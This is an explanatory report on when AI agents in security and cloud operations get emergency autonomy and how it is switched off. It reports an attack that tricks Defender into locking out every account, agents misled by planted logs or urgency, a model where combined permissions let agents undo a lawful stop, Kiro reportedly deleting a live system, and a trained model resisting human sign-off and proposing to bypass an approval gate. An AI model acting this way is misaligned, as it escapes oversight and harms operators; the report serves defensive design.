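Nearly all the favourable figures come from the sellers. Microsoft says that Defender stops ransomware attacks in 30 seconds on average and disrupts about 68,000 attacks a month. It doesn't say when the 30 seconds start. QNET's 128 seconds ran from the first detection, and QNET faced a different kind of attack, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

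If 1% of those 68,000 disruptions were mistakes, there would be about 680 mistakes a month. That is a small number across all of Microsoft's customers, but mistakes are probably more common at organisations whose administrators use unusual tools or log in at odd hours.

Microsoft also assesses its own detections, classifying them as right or wrong by combining the output of machine-learning models, signals from its other products and the judgement of its own experts. This is defensible because Microsoft can see far more attacks than any outsider. But the detector and the check could make the same mistake, which would then be counted as a success.

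The accuracy of predictive shielding, the function that paused Group Policy, is even harder to measure. Microsoft explains that it restricts accounts and devices that the attacker seems likely to reach next, which may include accounts that nobody has stolen. If Defender restricts a finance manager's account and the attacker never touches it, the record doesn't show whether the prediction was wrong or the restriction worked.

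Several of Darktrace's case studies describe what its tool would have done if the customer had let it act. In one, Darktrace observed an attacker taking over an account, but nobody approved the tool's suggestion to disable the account, and the compromise grew until staff stepped in. In another, from June 2024, a former employee downloaded customer details and payment information before anyone intervened. These cases are good evidence that confirmation can come too late. But Darktrace chose which cases to publish, so they can't show how often an analyst was right to decline a recommendation.

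Some evidence of business disruption comes from outside the companies, though not much. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a student paper for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, examines how automatic containment can harm the business using it. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes one of the paper's cases, from spring 2025. An employee typed a password into a fake website, and within minutes Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices.

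The response was correct, but the analysts didn't know it came from Defender. They saw restrictions appear on one device after another, thought an attacker was spreading through the network, and escalated the incident to the security leadership before someone worked out what had happened. Defender labels its actions, so the information was probably available. But a team that has never seen its emergency mode in action may not know where to look, which is another reason to include the analysts in drills.

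### Tests in simulated networks

Researchers can make an agent defend a simulated network thousands of times, which no company would allow on a real one. Many of these agents use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. In the second CAGE Challenge, a public contest that defence researchers from five allied countries organised in 2022, an agent defended a network of 13 machines. The agent lost 10 points each time the attacker disrupted the most important server, and 1 point each time it restored a machine from a clean copy, because restoring a machine interrupts the people using it.

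That second penalty discourages false alarms. Without it, an agent could score well by constantly restoring machines, and a company that installed such an agent would soon switch it off. The organisers' choice of 1 and 10 therefore shapes the agent's behaviour as much as the training does, and a hospital would want different numbers from a web shop.

Agents that do well on one network often can't run on another. A common design has a fixed number of inputs and outputs for each machine, so adding a machine changes the total and the agent can no longer run. Symes Thompson, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, instead had the agent treat each machine as a separate item in a list of any length. Their agent clearly beat the standard design when both trained on networks with varied layouts, and it showed some ability to defend networks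 of sizes it hadn't trained on.

This is encouraging, but the new networks came from the same simulator as the old ones. Real networks differ in more than size, since they also have faulty sensors, forgotten servers and staff who do unusual things for legitimate reasons. An agent based on a language model avoids the problem of fixed inputs because it can read a description of any network, but it may still defend that network poorly.

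### Turning containment against its owner

An attacker who can't disable a company's accounts may be able to get the company's own software to do it. Enriquez tested this on Defender in a laboratory network with 18 accounts. He imitated an intruder working by hand under many identities until Defender detected an attack with high confidence. Defender then disabled all 18 accounts, including the domain administrator's, which locked everyone out of the domain.

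One test on 18 accounts can't show how easily this attack would work in a company with thousands. The attacker also needs a way to act under many identities, which may mean stealing them first. In that case each account really is compromised, and disabling it is the right decision. The harm comes from disabling all 18, one after another, without checking whether anyone still has access, and a detector with 99% or even 100% precision wouldn't prevent that.

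Microsoft declined to comment on the paper, but told CSO Online that customers should keep the function on and exclude particular accounts or devices if necessary. Johannes Ullrich, SANS's dean of research, thinks these tools matter most for organisations with small security teams. He also warns that attackers can exploit an unconfigured tool to lock out administrators and delay the response. Small teams are likely to be the ones with unconfigured tools, since they have little time to set them up.

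Several limits can reduce the risk, and each gives the attacker something in return.

Excluding an account from containment keeps it working, but also protects any attacker who steals it. At the educational institution, the attacker was using administrators' accounts, which are the obvious ones to exclude.

Expiry ends a lockout without anyone's help, but the attacker can simply provoke another.

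A rate cap stops the agent after a set number of actions. With a cap of five accounts an hour, 13 of the 18 accounts in Enriquez's laboratory would have been untouched in the first hour. But Defender correctly restricted more than a dozen accounts and devices on the last day of the attack on the educational institution, and a cap of five on all such actions would have delayed more than half of them. An attacker who knew about the cap could also use it up on five unimportant accounts and then continue with a sixth.

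A cap on how many accounts an agent can disable works better if reaching it alerts someone, and if it counts important accounts separately from ordinary ones. For example, a company could let its agent disable ordinary accounts for up to, say, a tenth of the staff, and require a phone call before it disables more. The rule for administrators should be stricter, so that the agent can never disable the account of the last administrator who can still log in.

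The company should also keep one spare administrator account that nobody uses for daily work, exclude only that account from containment, and store its password offline. The password would be difficult to steal because people would rarely type it. Any login outside a drill or a declared emergency would be suspicious, so the company can set an alarm that alerts a person directly.

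## How do emergency modes work in running computer services?

Most outages of online services happen without an attacker, usually because someone at the company changed something, as at Cloudflare, or because more requests arrived than the servers could handle.

Site reliability engineers (SREs), the people who keep computer services running, have long used fixed automation to restart a program that has stopped responding, reroute traffic away from a failing server, or roll back a change to the previous version. These repairs can do harm even though a fault, unlike an intruder, doesn't try to trick the software into overreacting. If two servers are each working at 60% of capacity and one fails, rerouting its traffic pushes the other to 120%. When Knight Capital's staff rolled back their new code, they started Power Peg on seven more servers.

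Microsoft and Amazon now sell AI agents that choose the repair themselves. If two services show the same symptom, such an agent might restart one and give the other more capacity, depending on what it finds when investigating.

### Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's agent looks after services on Azure, the company's cloud, by running the same commands an engineer would type. Microsoft's *Run modes* describes how much the agent may do alone. In review mode, the agent proposes a change and waits for an administrator to press "Approve". In autonomous mode, it makes the change immediately and reports afterwards.

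Microsoft gives the example of an alert at 3:47 a.m. about a service running short of memory. The agent finds that memory use has reached 94% after climbing for two hours, that nobody has released new software recently, and that a restart fixed a similar problem in January. It recommends another restart, which brings memory use down to 42%. The modes differ only in whether the agent must wait for someone to wake up and approve the restart.

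Customers choose the mode separately for each response plan, which covers one kind of incident. For example, a company could let the agent restart web servers by itself but make it ask before acting on a database. When a plan is in autonomous mode, the next matching alert starts it without anyone having to declare an emergency.

The default settings conflict. A new response plan starts in autonomous mode, although Microsoft recommends review mode for incidents in production, meaning on systems that real customers use. But a new agent can only read until the customer gives it a role with more permissions. A customer who accepts both defaults therefore has an agent that is instructed to act alone but can't change anything. When the agent lacks a permission, it asks a user for temporary access, even in autonomous mode. If nobody is available to grant it at 3:47 a.m., the agent fails when it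 is needed.

Review mode can also be less strict than it sounds, because the agent asks for approval only for commands to Azure itself. It can send emails, post messages and start GitHub workflows without asking. Many companies use these workflows to release software, so an agent in review mode might be able to change a live service through them unless the company adds its own check.

Microsoft advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switch to autonomous mode for the kinds of incident where they consistently approve the proposals. This works well for common faults, but a fault that occurs twice a year on average has only about a 14% chance of appearing in four weeks.

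### AWS DevOps Agent

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has given its agent less freedom than Azure has. AWS introduced DevOps Agent in preview in December 2025 and released it generally in spring 2026, according to InfoQ's *AWS Announces General Availability of DevOps Agent for Automated Incident Investigation* (2026). AWS has since renamed it Ops Agent. The agent starts investigating by itself when an alarm arrives. According to AWS's *Document history*, it gained the ability to make changes on an operator's instruction on 25 August 2026, and staged repair plans on 2 December. It still has no equivalent of Azure's autonomous mode for these changes. The agent proposes an operation, its target and the steps for reversing it, and AWS says nothing runs until the operator approves.

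*I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)* (Takayama, 2026) examines the standard role that AWS offers for the agent, which allows almost everything except changes in nine services that manage accounts and identities. But the role only sets an upper limit. When an operator approves an operation, AWS issues temporary credentials for that operation on that target, and the operation goes ahead only if both the role and the credentials allow it.

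Takayama tried the agent on two deliberately broken systems. In the first, Takayama had deleted the rule that let an application reach its database. The agent proposed restoring the rule but couldn't, because the operation wasn't on AWS's list of supported actions, even though the role allowed it. In the second, the agent proposed adding a missing network route, Takayama approved, and the application recovered.

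Someone who had read only the role's permissions would have expected both repairs to work. A company that plans to rely on the agent should therefore test each repair it might need, including the approval.

| | Azure SRE Agent | AWS Ops Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Investigates without a request | Yes | Yes |
| Changes cloud resources without approval | In autonomous mode, if it has the permissions | No |
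| Access between incidents | Whatever roles the customer has assigned, usable at any time | A broad role, but no credentials for changes until someone approves one |
| Refuses even if its role allows it | Deletions, and commands to the store of passwords and keys | Deletions, loosening its own limits, and operations that pass a role to another service |

### The risk of idle permissions

Suppose a company gives its Azure agent permission to change a group of servers, and incidents there take up ten hours a month. For the other 720 hours or so, nearly 99% of the time, the permission isn't needed but still works. Someone who steals the agent's credentials can use it, and so can the agent if a planted log entry misleads it.

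Review mode doesn't remove the permission, so if a fault or a careless administrator switches the mode to autonomous, the agent can act immediately.

Idle permissions also tend to grow. Classmethod's *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026* (2026) tracks additions to the AWS agent's standard policy over several versions. AWS maintains this policy, so customers who use it receive the additions automatically. The additions let the agent read more data but not change anything, so the main risk is a leak. Still, a customer who reviewed the agent's access in the spring would have had outdated information by the summer.

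The alternative is to grant access only when the agent needs it and let it expire soon afterwards. A thief who copies a one-hour credential then has at most an hour to use it. However, the agent has to wait for access. Software can check a request and issue a credential within seconds, but a person may take 20 minutes, as in the worked example of the security agent.

A less obvious drawback is that the repair now depends on the system that grants access. Google Cloud (2026) reports an incident on 20 August 2026 that disrupted many of its services in Oregon for 2 hours and 22 minutes, including Identity and Access Management, which controls who may do what. An agent that needed new permissions there might have received them late or not at all.

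The access system's overall reliability is a poor measure of this risk. If the system works 99.9% of the time and emergencies happen at random, it will be down in only one emergency in a thousand. But if one in ten of the company's emergencies is a failure at its cloud provider that also takes down the access system, the system will be down in about one emergency in ten.

A reasonable compromise is to let the agent keep permission for a few small, reversible repairs, such as restarting one server or undoing the latest change, and require it to ask before doing anything else. The company would also need emergency ("break-glass") access that works when the usual access system is down.

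### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google Cloud's large outage in June 2025 began in Service Control, a system that checks that each request is authorised and within the customer's usage limits before it reaches Google's services. Ventrata, an affected customer, reproduces Google's incident report in full on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

- **29 May:** Google added a new kind of limit to Service Control and released the code one region at a time. The faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived, and none arrived during the release. Google had prepared a "red button", a kill switch for that part of the code.
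- **12 June, about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time:** Someone added a policy with blank fields. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed in every region, restarted and crashed again.
- **Within 2 minutes:** Engineers were investigating.
- **Within 10 minutes:** They had found the cause and were preparing the red button.
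- **After about 25 minutes:** The red button was ready to send out.
- **Within 40 minutes:** It had reached every region, and the smaller ones started to recover.

The largest regions took longer. In us-central1, the restarting copies of Service Control all read data from the same database at once and overloaded it. Google had to slow the restarts and send some traffic to other databases. That region took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover fully.

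Google released the program region by region, but this was only a partial test because the feature that later failed never ran during the rollout. The feature itself was not released gradually, which Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Arent Enough*, considers the most embarrassing part of the incident. Engineers usually release a feature gradually with a feature flag, a setting that keeps new code off until they turn it on for a few projects at a time. Google says a flag would have exposed the fault before it reached customers.

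The red button worked, but engineers needed about 30 minutes to prepare and distribute it after they found the cause. An AI agent that diagnosed the fault instantly would have saved at most 10 of the first 40 minutes. Cloudflare's kill switch, by contrast, spread a fault within seconds. Few companies will know how quickly their off switch works until they time it.

#### Why restarting made it worse

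Suppose 10,000 programs restart together, and each needs one piece of data from a database that can answer 1,000 requests a second. The database could serve them all in ten seconds if each program asked once and waited. But programs usually ask again when they get no answer, so new requests arrive faster than the database can clear the old ones.

The standard remedy is randomised exponential backoff. Each program waits a random time before retrying, and the range it picks from doubles after every failure. If the 10,000 requests are spread over 20 seconds, the database gets about 500 a second, which it can handle. Service Control didn't use randomised backoff, and Google promised to check that its other systems did.

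A repair agent could cause the same overload by restarting 10,000 crashed programs at once, even if each restart looked sensible on its own. A company that pre-authorises restarts should therefore cap how many the agent may make at a time, as it should for disabling accounts.

#### Losing the alarm as well

Google took about an hour to post its first public notice because the outage had also taken down its status page. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too. A repair agent on the same cloud might have received no alert or been unable to send commands. Running the agent with a different provider would be safer, although that means giving an outside system powerful access.

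Google also promised to make Service Control "fail open", so that requests still go through when a check breaks. That is a good choice for usage limits, because the worst result is that some customers briefly exceed them. It would be a bad choice for authorisation checks, since anyone who could break the check could then get in.

### How well do agents diagnose and repair faults?

The most realistic public test so far is probably *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), which gives an agent a working online service, breaks something in it, and leaves the agent to find and fix the fault. It includes 90 such problems, from wrong settings to failing disks, and can add "noise", small unrelated faults that come and go as they would in a real system.

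The agent first submits a diagnosis, which a language model marks against a list of nine yes-or-no questions. The marks matched a human expert's verdict in 95 of 100 sampled cases. The agent then attempts a repair, and a program checks whether the service has recovered.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis and repair, no noise | With noise | Average repair time, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 12 minutes |
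| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 40% | 13 minutes |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 53% | 46% | 6 minutes |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 27% | 27% | 22 minutes |

Stratus is an agent designed for this work, while Claude Code and Codex are general programming agents. In the average times, runs that hit the 30-minute limit count as 30 minutes. Anthropic and OpenAI have released much stronger models since, so today's agents would probably score higher.

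The kinds of mistakes the agents made may persist after their scores are out of date. All the agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause. Sometimes an agent found evidence of the real fault but dismissed it because it didn't fit the unrelated fault it was investigating. When a disk was returning intermittent errors, Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application, and neither proposed checking the disk in any run.

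The agents did much worse on 13 problems of kinds that earlier benchmarks lacked. Without noise, Claude Code diagnosed and repaired 28% of these, compared with 61% of the problems from older benchmarks. With noise, it scored 49% on the 13. That increase is hard to explain except by chance, so the exact figures for this group aren't very reliable.

Agents also repaired many faults they had misunderstood. Without noise, Claude Code fixed 84% of the problems it had diagnosed correctly and 54% of those it hadn't. Some of these agents corrected themselves while trying repairs, but others matched a familiar symptom to a familiar fix. In the middle of the night, a fix without an explanation may be good enough. But Microsoft's example agent restarted a service that had also needed a restart in January, so whatever was filling the memory was presumably still there.

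A benchmark can accidentally reward an agent for clearing an alert without fixing the fault. Clark and colleagues report that a program that just keeps restarting things can pass 8 of the 18 repair problems in ITBench, an older test, this way. High scores on ITBench could therefore overstate how well an agent repairs services.

AWS has reported a higher figure for its own agent. According to Kazuya's transcript in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, AWS said the agent found the root cause in 86% of more than 1,000 internal incidents. Using real incidents is an advantage over SREGym, but AWS was judging its own product on its own systems.

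#### OpenAI's agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measured how its coding agents performed in the company's own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded without human help in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model. The estimate was only 25% for tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

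The agents are also improving quickly. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Neither kind of work is quite the same as repairing an outage, and the tasks may differ in difficulty as well as type. Still, the gap suggests that a company should trust an agent to watch a service before trusting it to write new code for that service in an emergency. Restarting a program or rolling back a change needs no new code, which is another reason to prefer those repairs.

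#### When is an unreliable agent still worth using?

An agent that fails a quarter of the time can still shorten outages if the company calls an engineer when it starts the agent. Suppose an engineer takes 35 minutes to wake up, log in and fix a fault, while the agent fixes three out of four faults in 12 minutes. Starting both at once cuts the average outage from 35 minutes to about 18.

This assumes that the agent's failed attempts do no harm. A single failed attempt that kept the service down for an extra 13 hours would cancel out the time saved in about 45 incidents.

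### Kiro and the AWS outage

In December 2025, one AWS service was reportedly down for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes to it. Kiro is not an emergency system, but the case shows the harm an agent with broad permissions can do.

The press account comes from the Financial Times, which spoke to four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder repeats the main claim in its headline, *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never released it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

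Amazon disputes this account. It blames "user error", a role with the wrong permissions, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. No customer contacted Amazon about it. In its public statement, Amazon calls the interruption "brief" and mentions neither the 13 hours nor the deletion.

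The accounts also differ on a second incident. In its statement, Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder reports a narrower denial, that the second incident didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both could be true if something did go wrong elsewhere at Amazon.

The two sides disagree less on the main question than they seem to. The role allowed Kiro to delete the system, and Kiro, if the press account is right, chose to do it. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* accepts that a person could have made the same error but points out that an AI agent made this one. Amazon is right that tighter permissions would have prevented the outage, but an engineer with the same permissions might not have picked the same repair.

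It is unclear whether anyone approved the deletion. An AWS spokesperson said in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* that Kiro, by default, asks before taking any action. If the engineer approved it, the approval was a weak check, but if someone had turned approvals off, the role's permissions were the only barrier left.

Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. A second reviewer might well have questioned the deletion, but in an emergency the company would need two people to be available instead of one.

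The Azure and AWS operations agents will not delete anything. This rule is quicker than a review and would probably have stopped this particular repair, but it wouldn't stop every repair with the same effect. An agent could reduce a service to zero running copies without deleting it, and customers still couldn't use it.

Rebuilding a broken system from scratch is often a good repair if the steps come in a safer order. The agent could build the new system first, check that it works, move customers to it, and leave the old one for a person to delete the next day. If rebuilding turned out to be the wrong decision, the company would have paid for extra servers overnight.

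## Who may switch autonomy on, and how is it switched off again?

A company that keeps autonomy in reserve has to decide who or what can turn it on. It can authorize one named person, or two people who must agree. It can also write a rule that activates the agent when certain measurements cross a set threshold, or let the AI system decide for itself.

| Who holds the switch | Speed | Likely error | Who answers for the result |
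|---|---|---|---|
| One named person | Minutes, or hours if nobody can reach them | Acts too late, or approves without understanding | That person, and the company that gave them the job |
| Two people together | As slow as the slower of the two | Misses a genuine emergency | Both, so each may rely on the other to check |
| A rule set in advance | Seconds | Fires on a harmless event, or misses an attack its author didn't foresee | Whoever approved the rule |
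| The AI system | Seconds | Misreads the situation, or an attacker misleads it | The company, though no person made the decision |

### One person or two

In the worked example, it took 20 minutes to get the head of security to declare an emergency. Suppose two managers each take between 5 and 35 minutes to respond, with every time in that range equally likely. One manager takes 20 minutes on average. If both must agree, the average rises to 25 minutes, but if either may act alone, it falls to 15. Letting either manager act suits reversible steps such as disconnecting a laptop. Requiring both is better for a plant shutdown, where a mistake does far more harm than a ten-minute delay.

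Giving the switch to someone more senior can also make it too slow to use, as happened when Patriot crews lost their authority to fire.

People often approve AI actions that they should reject. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who checked an AI agent's actions one at a time approved 96 of the 238 actions that overstepped its task (40%). People may be even less critical in an emergency. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes a 2016 study in which a robot guided people through a simulated fire. The robot had already malfunctioned, but every participant followed it towards a blocked exit instead of taking a clearly marked safe route.

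Naming one person makes it clear whom to blame, but that person may not deserve the blame. Htin calls such a person a "liability sponge". After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide. Htin considers such lapses of attention predictable, as Hawley did with Patriot's crews. A head of security who has two minutes at three in the morning to read an agent's summary isn't much better placed to oversee that agent.

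Htin would hold the company liable for giving someone an oversight role that people can't perform. US courts often judge negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a second approver on call costs $60,000 a year and reduces the yearly chance of a mistaken $10 million shutdown by one percentage point. The precaution prevents an average of $100,000 in losses a year, which is more than it costs, so a company that left it out could well be negligent.

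Some of Htin's remedies take too long for an emergency. One is to make people record their own reasoning before they see the software's recommendation. Approvers could still do this in drills, which would show whether they can reach a sensible decision without the agent.

### A rule set in advance

A rule can handle the clear cases and leave the rest to a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a three-stage gate that blocks anything on a forbidden list, then allows anything on a low-risk list, and sends everything else to a person. People then see fewer requests, so they are less likely to approve them by reflex. The gate depends on sorting actions correctly by how reversible they are and how much harm a mistake would do.

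Good rules are hard to write. In the permissions experiment, users who wrote their own policies blocked less overreach than those who approved actions one by one. The gap was 25 percentage points among the first 94 participants, though only 16 of them wrote policies and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 40 points. The result was similar after the researchers recruited more policy writers. This is a reason to test rules before relying on them, and a security team that tests its rules against old incidents should do better than these users.

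If a rule activates the agent whenever the agent's own confidence exceeds 95%, the agent can effectively switch itself on. A better rule would use a measurement the agent can't alter, such as the number of files changed on a server it has no permission to write to.

### The AI system itself

Microsoft Defender already determines without human input when an attack is under way, but it can then take only the actions on Microsoft's list. A general-purpose agent that could declare its own emergency would be riskier, because false urgency could affect both its judgement and its permissions.

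*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested whether models would follow a regulation when an employee pressured them not to. When the prompt presented the regulation only as information, mentioned a low fine and gave the model no mandate to comply, a claim of urgency cut compliance to 9% or less in every model, and to zero in most. An employee who bluntly overruled the regulation had less effect. GPT-OSS still complied 67% of the time and Qwen 12%.

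These instructions were deliberately weak, and a company would presumably give its agent firmer ones. But requiring models to comply helped some more than others, so a company would have to test its own agent and wording before letting the agent judge what counts as an emergency.

### Narrow emergency permissions

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, by Sahoo and Shenk, proposes replacing one general emergency setting with several narrow permissions. Each has a purpose, a maximum duration, a named issuer, an independent reviewer and a statement of how it affects the protections that must survive the emergency. Agents may request a permission but may not approve it or decide its scope.

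Sahoo and Shenk are writing about military computing, but the idea carries over easily to the invented company:

| Part of the permission | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Disconnect laptops in one office |
| Maximum duration | Four hours |
| Issuer | The head of security or a named deputy |
| Reviewer | An auditor who doesn't report to the head of security |
| Protections it can't change | Logging, the kill switch and the last working administrator's account |

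A general emergency flag would change many policies at once. Suppose the company has five emergency permissions for each of four offices. Responding to an attack on laptops in one office may require only one of these 20 permissions, but the flag would turn on all of them. An attacker who set the flag, or an employee who set it by mistake, would do far more damage than with a narrow permission.

The flag would also be harder to turn off, because it would have to stay on as long as anyone needed one of the 20. Emergencies in different places may start and end at different times, and different people may have the authority to declare them.

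Narrow permissions can cause delays, though. If the intruder moves to a second office, the agent has to ask again and wait for approval. The head of security could also choose the wrong permission in a hurry, so drills should include choosing the permission as well as using it.

#### Safe permissions can be dangerous together

Sahoo and Shenk also show why reviewing each permission separately isn't enough. In their model, civilian authorities have lawfully stopped a high-risk AI program, and five agents run the computing system around it. An emergency package relaxes four rules, each relaxation approved by a different office. Some combinations of these relaxations let the agents undo the stop, although no single one does.

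For example, one relaxation lets a scheduling agent mark the program as critical, and another lets emergency roles be renewed. Together, they allow the scheduler to create a standby copy that the stop order doesn't cover. A second agent, whose job is to restore interrupted services, can then start the copy, so the program runs again even though every agent has followed its own rules.

Of the 16 possible selections from the package, including none and all four, seven allow the stop to fail. Sahoo and Shenk worked this out by hand for one invented system whose agents follow fixed rules, so it doesn't measure how often such failures happen in practice. But it shows that a reviewer needs to see all the permissions in force together. At the invented company, permissions to disconnect laptops and to disable accounts could together lock out the people who would reverse either action.

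Sahoo and Shenk want different parties to request, approve, use and review emergency access. A small company without enough staff for this could have its monitoring software request access and a separate agent use it, with one person approving and another reviewing the next day.

### How to end an emergency

Permission for autonomy should expire automatically. Putting the end time in the credential is safer than relying on a cancellation message from headquarters. An office that has lost its network connection may never receive the message, but its machines can still reject an expired credential if their clocks are right.

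Someone other than the person who last authorized the agent's autonomy should decide whether to renew it, using fresh evidence. The alert that justified the first four hours shouldn't also justify the next four. The person deciding also has to distinguish signs of an attack from effects of the agent's response. For example, a laptop that the agent has disconnected stops reporting, which may look suspicious to someone who doesn't know why.

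How long autonomy stays on can depend more on how readily people renew the permission than on its time limit. Suppose the emergency was a false alarm and each permission lasts four hours. If the person deciding renews it one time in five, autonomy stays on for five hours on average. If they renew it 19 times out of 20, it stays on for an average of 80 hours.

**Return to a tested state.** Many cloud systems have a controller that automatically restarts stopped programs. If staff stop a program before withdrawing the controller's authority to restart it, the controller may start it again. Sahoo and Shenk therefore recommend withdrawing that authority before stopping the program or at the same moment.

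Staff should then look for anything the agent left behind, such as scheduled jobs, extra copies, changed network routes and notes that other agents might read. They should restore a configuration that the company has already tested and fix the weakness that let the intruder in, rather than simply restore the state from just before the emergency, which probably contains that weakness.

After an emergency, the reviewer should ask whether it was real, whether a narrower permission would have been enough, and whether new evidence supported each renewal. The record should include refused requests so that the reviewer can find refusals that let an attack continue, as well as permissions that were too generous.

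### Do temporary powers really end?

Legal states of emergency also rely on time limits and renewal, and some have lasted far longer than the events that caused them.

In 1973 a US Senate committee found four national emergencies still in force, the oldest from 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one in November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents kept renewing the emergency every year for more than four decades. By early 2019, presidents had declared nearly 60 emergencies under the Act, and about half were still in force.

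France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015. The government could impose it for only 12 days without parliament's approval, but parliament extended it six times, and it lasted almost two years. As it ended, a new law made versions of several emergency powers permanent.

The US case also shows the risk of letting the person who holds a power block its removal. The 1976 Act originally let Congress end an emergency by its own vote. After a 1983 Supreme Court ruling on such votes, Congress changed the Act so that it needs either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In 2019 Congress voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed the resolution. A company would repeat this mistake if it let the head of security both declare an emergency and overrule anyone who tried to end it.

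These examples don't show how long a typical emergency lasts, because people remember the ones that dragged on. Emergencies after storms and floods often end without attracting much attention. Many of the long US emergencies were declared because the law requires an emergency before a president can impose certain economic sanctions, and they are renewed deliberately to keep those sanctions in place.

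Another difference is that a president may gain politically from keeping emergency powers, while a company's security team mostly gains convenience. A company can also make its time limits harder to ignore, since an expired credential stops working automatically. Even so, yearly renewal has proved a weak limit on presidents because it takes them almost no effort, and renewal could easily become a weak limit on a head of security who only has to click a button.

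### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that target only objects and defend crewed bases or vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for manual control.

The January 2023 version of the directive, the latest listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, also exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Both exemptions remove the extra senior review but not the other requirements, such as testing and legal review. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need.

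Commanders and operators still decide whether to activate a weapon. The directive requires designers to give them clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off.

According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the rules within 90 days and a review every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* said that people often confuse "operator-supervised" weapons with other kinds. This confusion matters because the exemption depends on supervision.

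A U.S. Senate panel has approved a bill that would put more of this into law. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the bill would require human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. It would also require records of how a system selected its targets, which investigators would need after a mistaken activation.

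### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to disregard or override the system's output and to halt the system safely with a stop button or similar control. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, the Act requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, except in some police and border work.

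Htin complains that laws like this require an overseer without ensuring that the overseer can do the job. That is slightly unfair, because Article 14 requires providers to help overseers stay aware of their tendency to trust the machine too much. But it sets no test of whether overseers can catch the machine's mistakes.

A high-risk system must normally pass an assessment before anyone uses it. Under Article 46, a national authority can allow its use for a limited time while the assessment continues, if there are exceptional reasons such as public security or protecting people's lives and health. Police and civil protection authorities can start using the system without this permission when there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, but they must apply for it during the use or promptly afterwards. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and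 discard the results.

Discarding the results makes sense for a list of suspects, but it can't undo an action the system has already taken. Article 46 also doesn't waive human oversight, because the authority may approve only a system that meets the Act's other requirements, including Article 14.

The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments postpone the application of Article 14 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 46 has little practical effect before the new dates, since there is no compulsory assessment to defer.

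The invented company's security agent would probably not count as high-risk. The Act covers safety components of critical infrastructure, but its preamble says that components used solely for cybersecurity shouldn't qualify.

### Will the agent accept being switched off?

A company may also face an agent that argues for keeping its autonomy. In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained versions of open models on different sets of written principles. The "virtuous" versions learned to value their own judgement and dignity, while the "subordinate" ones learned to defer to human authority.

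In one test, a second AI played a colleague who pressed the model to give up some power or freedom. In the published example, a virtuous model reviewed legal documents without a person checking each decision. It argued against adding human sign-off and refused to comply fully when told that sign-off would become company policy. It then said it would ask for urgent documents to be allowed to bypass a technical approval gate.

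That exchange is weak evidence about ordinary agents because it is a single conversation with a specially trained model. The model's instructions included praise for its record of working alone. The tester deliberately gave poor reasons for the new check and was the first to suggest bypassing the gate.

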